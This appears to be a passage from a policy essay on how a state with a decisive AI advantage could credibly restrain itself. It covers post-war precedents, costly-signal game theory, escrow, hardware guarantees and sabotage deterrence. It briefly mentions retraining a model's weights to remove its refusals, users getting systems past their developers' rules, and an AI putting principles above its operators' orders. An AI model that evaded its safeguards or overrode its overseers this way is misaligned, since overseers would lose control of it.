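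After 1945 the Allies also restricted scientific research. American troops destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines used in nuclear physics, and the US War Department later admitted this was a mistake. The Allies banned applied nuclear research in Germany. West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and in 1955 it joined NATO and regained most of its freedom. Its neighbours could tolerate its new army partly because it was now an ally.

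Just-war theory allows a victor to disarm an aggressor, but restrictions on AI could reach much further into civilian life. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian uses of AI are so closely connected that checking compliance would expose a state's military and economic secrets. Lowland could keep a modern economy without tanks, but perhaps not without advanced chips.

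Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. If so, Upland could ban only such projects and allow Lowland all other AI. Their view looks doubtful in 2026 because the most advanced systems are mostly commercial products. A limit on the size of AI projects might still be less intrusive than a ban on particular uses.

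The restrictions might also have to be permanent and apply to countries that had never fought the winner. The usual justification for disarming a country is that it committed aggression, and that justification does not apply to a neutral country with a good research programme.

The winner could reply that another country might lose control of a dangerous AI and harm everyone. pimpale traces a similar idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, who proposed using a safe AI to halt all competing projects that might be unsafe. If the danger were real and imminent, this would be a serious argument for some restrictions, even on neutral countries. But if the winner alone judged the danger, it could use the same argument to protect its monopoly. The argument also supports safety limits on the winner's own AI.

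### Supervision without independent states

The League and the UN could supervise mandates and trust territories because other states received reports and criticised the administering power. If every state were subject to the winner, a similar council could still meet, but its members would depend on the winner for their safety.

How serious this problem is depends on the kind of advantage. Under subnuclear dominance, other nuclear-armed states would remain independent and could object on behalf of weaker countries, or they might stay silent in return for concessions, as some governments have done over Western Sahara. Under a strategic monopoly, no state could safely object, so any effective check would have to come from the winner's institutions or from arrangements it could no longer undo.

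## Whether a dominant power could bind itself to give power back

A state might accept limits on itself while others are still strong enough to insist on them, and later find them hard to escape. The winners of several great wars accepted limits of some kind when they could have taken more.

### Why earlier winners accepted limits

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) compares the settlements that followed the largest modern wars. Winning such a war brings a state a windfall of power. It can then dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their quarrels, or set up institutions that limit everyone, including itself. Ikenberry argues that the leading states have increasingly chosen institutions since 1815.

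After Napoleon's defeat, Britain gave back most of the Dutch colonies it had captured, including Java, and joined an alliance whose members agreed to meet regularly. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson made the League of Nations central to the peace settlement, but the Senate kept the United States out of it. The United States went furthest after 1945. By 1951 it had helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan.

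Ikenberry explains this as an exchange. Weaker states fear that the winner will either dominate them or abandon them, and institutions reduce both fears, so those states have less reason to resist. The winner gives up some immediate gains in return for an order that may outlast its lead. He compares a good settlement to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winner cannot use one victory to rule forever. He thinks the exchange works best between democracies, whose commitments are harder to reverse.

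One of his examples is that the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. He argues that Soviet leaders worried less about German power because Western institutions contained it. Those institutions may well have helped, but the Soviet government was also desperately short of money, and West Germany paid billions of marks towards the cost of bringing Soviet troops home.

The main objection is that these limits lasted only while they suited the winner. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubted that institutions such as NATO effectively limit a dominant state's power. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to bind other states while staying as free as possible itself. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the IMF to block major changes. In 1971 President Nixon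 broke a central promise of the post-war monetary system by refusing to keep exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which had become too expensive. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after failing to get the Security Council's approval. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry tested his argument against that war and against what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order.

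The institutions did make some abuses harder. Turkey, a NATO ally, refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. But the institutions did not prevent the United States from invading anyway.

Ikenberry's argument is also hard to apply to AI because a decisive strategic advantage is supposed to last indefinitely. A winner that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to build institutions that will protect it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less need of such protection. The United States also needed its allies' willing cooperation after 1945 because it had a Soviet rival.

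The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, notes that the United States had at least the threat of a decisive advantage between 1945 and 1949, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to use its position to make other countries disarm. In 1946, the United States instead offered to give up its monopoly through the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have taken control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have disposed of its bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, since it would otherwise have had to accept inspection and forgo its own bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

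### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable before it gained an AI advantage. They call it "trampling" to use that advantage to destroy another country's independence or threaten its survival. A rival that expected this might attack first, and even a war the United States won would be very damaging. They therefore present restraint as a way to protect American security, not as a favour to rivals, but claim only that it deserves to be weighed against other options.

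They identify two obstacles. The *power-shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that the government that has to keep the promise may differ from the one that made it. An election could bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders could change their minds as dominance came within reach, so good behaviour now is weak evidence of how the state will behave later.

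States usually make promises believable through costly signals, actions that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean them. There are four kinds:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would cost its leaders votes and allies |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI systems follow rules |
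| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of continuing that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | A deposit held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs do little to bind the state because it incurs them whether or not it keeps its promise. Once it has the advantage, breaking the promise is as attractive as before. Tying hands and reducible costs do change the state's incentives, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties would be. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefits. Other governments punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings.

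The alternative is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which removes the option of trampling a rival. For instance, a state's AI systems might be unable to design a disarming first strike, or might refuse to help with one no matter who gave the order. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear from those systems, but convincing the rival would be very hard.

### How large the penalty has to be

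This example puts invented numbers into Patell and Guest's algebra. Suppose Upland will soon have a decisive advantage over Lowland and promises not to use it. Lowland is still strong enough to start a war. If there is no war and Upland keeps its promise, both countries score 0. If there is a war now, each scores −20. If Upland breaks its promise later, Lowland scores −200.

Upland might have a restrained government, which sees no gain in dominating Lowland, or an aggressive one, which values domination at 100. Lowland cannot tell which. The table gives each government's score if it breaks its word:

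| Penalty for breaking the promise | Restrained government | Aggressive government | What the aggressive government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Breaks it |
| 30 | −30 | 70 | Breaks it |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | Has no preference |
| 120 | −120 | −20 | Keeps it |

Any penalty above 100 is enough to deter the aggressive government if it is certain to be paid. If Upland had an even chance of escaping payment, the penalty would have to be above 200.

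Both governments would agree to a penalty of 120, since they would lose 20 in a war if they refused and nothing by keeping the promise. Lowland would therefore learn nothing about Upland's intentions from its agreement, and only the penalty would protect Lowland.

A sunk cost fails for a related reason. The aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. The restrained government would accept up to 20 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and get to dominate Lowland.

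The power shift makes a fixed penalty a weaker deterrent. If AI growth raised the value of domination from 100 to 1,000 by the time Upland had its advantage, a penalty fixed at 120 would still leave the aggressive government with a gain of 880.

Suppose the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, and Lowland trusts the present government but thinks an aggressive one might replace it (a type shift). If the chance of this is 5 per cent, Lowland's expected loss from waiting is 10, less than the 20 it would lose by going to war, so it waits. If the chance is 15 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 30, so it attacks. The break-even point is 10 per cent. A sufficiently large penalty would solve this problem too, because it would bind the new government as well.

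By the same arithmetic, smaller measures might also help. Suppose Lowland puts the chance that Upland will ever get the advantage at 50 per cent, and the chance that Upland would then abuse it at 30 per cent. The combined risk is 15 per cent, which is high enough for Lowland to go to war. If Upland's promises halve the second figure, the risk falls to 7.5 per cent and Lowland waits. Patell and Guest argue more generally that a modest amount of reassurance could be enough to prevent a war, because a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would gain one and whether it would want to trample anyone.

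But the calculation depends on Lowland's ability to start a costly war. If Lowland were too weak to do so, as most countries would be, Upland would lose nothing by refusing to promise anything. The promise is also much narrower than a trust. Upland could leave Lowland formally independent and still control its data centres and money.

### Six ways to bind a state

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures. A government could adopt some of them now, but others depend on technology that does not exist.

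The simplest option is to write respect for *sovereignty into AI systems' specifications*. A specification sets out how a developer wants a system to behave, and the developer trains the system to follow it. Companies already publish them. The government could have them include a rule, based on the UN Charter, that the system must not help to destroy another country's independence. However, training does not make AI systems fully reliable, and users have often got them to do things their developers had forbidden. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also retrain it cheaply to stop refusing, so rivals would have to check that nobody had done this.

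The rule would also be hard to write as an instruction to a machine. A ban on helping with any attack across a border would also block help with attacks made in self-defence, such as Ukraine's advance into Kursk. If the rule made an exception for self-defence, somebody would have to decide who the aggressor was, and they would face Vattel's difficulty that every government claims to be in the right.

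A system that refused to trample anyone might still help build a successor that would not refuse. Each generation could have a duty to pass the rule on to the next, but nobody knows how to make that work reliably, and a method that worked could also make a bad rule permanent.

*Hardware limits* would restrict AI systems through the chips they run on. Engineers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices attached to AI chips that would enforce agreed limits. In 2025 the engineers thought the technology might take several more years. Even if it worked, an AI system with no obvious military skill could still do research that led to new weapons. The limits would also apply only to chips fitted with the devices. A rival would need to know that the United States had no secret data centre full of ordinary chips, which might require it to track much of the country's computing power,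 something few governments would welcome from an adversary.

A dominant power could also bind itself with *internal approval rules*, many of which already exist in some form. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally withdraw them within 60 days. Patell and Guest suggest consulting Congress before any first strike, limiting access to AI systems that lack the sovereignty rule, and telling more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint.

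Presidents have often found ways around such rules. The Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities", and the Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, but it counted only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI attack might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Congress might also support the attack. Still, these rules require little money and no new technology, and they give opponents of an attack some chance to stop it.

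The other three proposals are more speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to them today.

In an *escrow* arrangement, a neutral party would hold something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. One proposal is to use AI chips, because the United States could keep them in a country it did not control and still use them over the internet. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Companies already use chips in foreign data centres, but no government has put them there as security for a promise.

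The deposit held in escrow would have to be worth more than world domination, and its value might shrink as AI made the United States richer. One proposal is to use historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. The United States might also use its new weapons to take the deposit back, and the host would have to be brave enough to destroy the property of the strongest state in the world. Russia had large reserves within reach of Western governments in 2022 and invaded Ukraine anyway. But nobody had told Russia beforehand that an invasion would cost it the money, so its case is not quite a test of escrow.

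In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons that can be used only for defence. One version would fire only after detecting an attack, and a simpler one would switch itself off when it entered a certain country's airspace. Governments already have locks that stop individual officers from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, but these locks don't restrain the government that holds the codes.

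If a shield unlocked only when it detected an attack, its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that only had to detect its own location would be harder to deceive. With either design, rivals would need to know that shields made up most of the arsenal and that the owner was not secretly building ordinary weapons. A limit on where missiles can fly also wouldn't prevent a cyberattack on a power grid.

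*Automatic degradation* would punish a state by damaging its own assets. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch might cut the power to the military's data centres. No such system exists. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September over the objections of Iran and Russia. But the clause threatened only the weaker party, and the United States suffered no automatic penalty when it abandoned the agreement in 2018.

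A false alarm could be disastrous for a state that had accepted such a system, and an enemy might cause one on purpose. A way to cancel the punishment would make false alarms less dangerous, but a dominant state could also use it to escape punishment after a real attack.

### What the mechanisms add to a trust

An occupier is like a trustee who keeps few accounts, cannot be dismissed by any court, and has no fixed date for leaving. Some of these proposals could help fill these gaps, though their main purpose is to prevent a war between great powers.

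*Accounts* are the easiest to improve. If AI systems ran part of Lowland's administration for Upland, they could keep a record of every order they carried out, which is more than most occupiers have provided. Inspectors could compare this record with the chips and data centres they had counted. Upland might leave things out, but this would be harder to hide if Lowland held a separate copy. The record would still be of little use if nobody could safely complain about what was in it.

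Escrow and automatic degradation come closest to *removal*, since they would take power away from a trustee that abused it. But a court that removes a trustee also appoints a new one. Switching off Upland's data centres might shut down systems that Lowland's hospitals depend on, with no one else ready to run them. Any such mechanism would need a successor to take over, with its own staff and working copies of the software.

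A dominant state's own citizens might be better able to remove a government that broke its trust. They could vote it out, or a court could order it to stop, without anyone having to defeat the state. These checks would not help much if voters liked the benefits of domination, or if the few people in control of the AI used it to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Such a system would be easier to design in public and without hurry, which a race would not allow.

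*Termination* gets the least attention. One version of escrow would return the deposit some years after the United States reached a certain level of AI development. Rivals could use that time to negotiate or catch up, but the protection would then end. A trust instead needs a date after which the trustee's power ends.

Upland could, for example, build the systems that govern Lowland to stop accepting Upland's orders after five years. Only an elected government in Lowland could extend the period, and only with the approval of an outside body. Italy's trusteeship over Somaliland had a fixed end date and Italy kept to it, but Italy was in no position to refuse. Upland could get around the limit by installing new systems without an end date. That would be harder if Lowland's own officials had the keys and training to run the old systems, which Lowland would also need to govern itself afterwards.

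Most of these arrangements would have to be in place before Upland gained its advantage, while other states could still demand inspections or refuse to sell it chips. A few years later, those states might have no way to pressure Upland into agreeing.

### Preventing the advantage instead

If promises of restraint are so hard to make credible, it may be better to prevent any state from becoming powerful enough to break one. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in whether they rely on threats or agreement.

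Hendrycks and colleagues favour deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage. They argue that great powers will sabotage a rival's project before it can produce a superintelligence that could dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A builder could hardly prevent this, because a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies could damage it in the meantime.

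They want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack means and by placing big data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, which would let rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), an essay for the research organisation RAND, rejects this idea. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. In his view, neither would know when to attack, because there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable, and each might start a war over a misunderstanding. He also points out that nuclear deterrence depended on being able to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends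 on attacking first.

Mazarr's first objection is weaker against cyberattacks, which do not have to destroy every site to delay a project. His point about timing is harder to answer, especially when the leading models have been only weeks or months apart. Sabotage by bombing a data centre in peacetime would also normally violate the UN Charter's rule against force, since a rival's progress in research is not an armed attack. The states doing it would be breaking that rule to preserve a world in which it could still be enforced.

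Katzke and Futerman hope for an agreement not to race. They think an AI race is closer to a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer not to race if the other does not, because racing could lead to a war, a loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy at home. Many people assume instead that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

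They illustrate this with scores. If both sides hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. Inspections would not have to be perfect to produce that much trust.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other side would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, racing would always be the better choice, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive government that valued domination highly and thought it could control its AI might well see the game that way. The argument is therefore strongest if leaders on both sides believe that superintelligence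 would be dangerous even to the winner.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly the abilities that an agreement would ban, and that a treaty without good verification would be ineffective. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, though they admit that inspection would be harder if developers could spread the work over many small sites. They are more pessimistic than Patell and Guest about promises backed by penalties, because they think no realistic commitment can change what a state prefers when it believes its survival is at stake. They consider inspection more useful because it lets each side see whether the other is cheating in time to respond.

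Mazarr proposes a milder kind of mutual restraint. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and both would keep developing AI so that neither fell far behind. They would watch each other's progress closely and protect their power grids, networks and data centres so that no sudden attack could succeed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, better at some tasks than others, and thinks no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest.

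He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, since the two governments trust each other too little. Most of the safety would come from being able to survive an attack and retaliate. His plan therefore depends less on good faith than a treaty does, and is less likely to start a war than sabotage is. But it relies on his forecast. If AI research sped up suddenly, two countries that had both kept investing would be in the race that Katzke and Futerman want to avoid, and the defences might be out of date before anyone finished building them. His plan would be worth following in the meantime, because secure power grids and hospitals are useful however fast AI develops.

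Unlike a promise of restraint, these proposals would leave several states with enough power to resist a would-be ruler. They would do less for countries outside that group. Washington and Beijing could deter each other and still each control the AI systems that dozens of smaller countries depended on. A country like Lowland would have no data centres worth sabotaging and perhaps no seat at the negotiations. Its best protection might be to keep the ability to run its hospitals, courts and tax office if a foreign supplier switched off the software.
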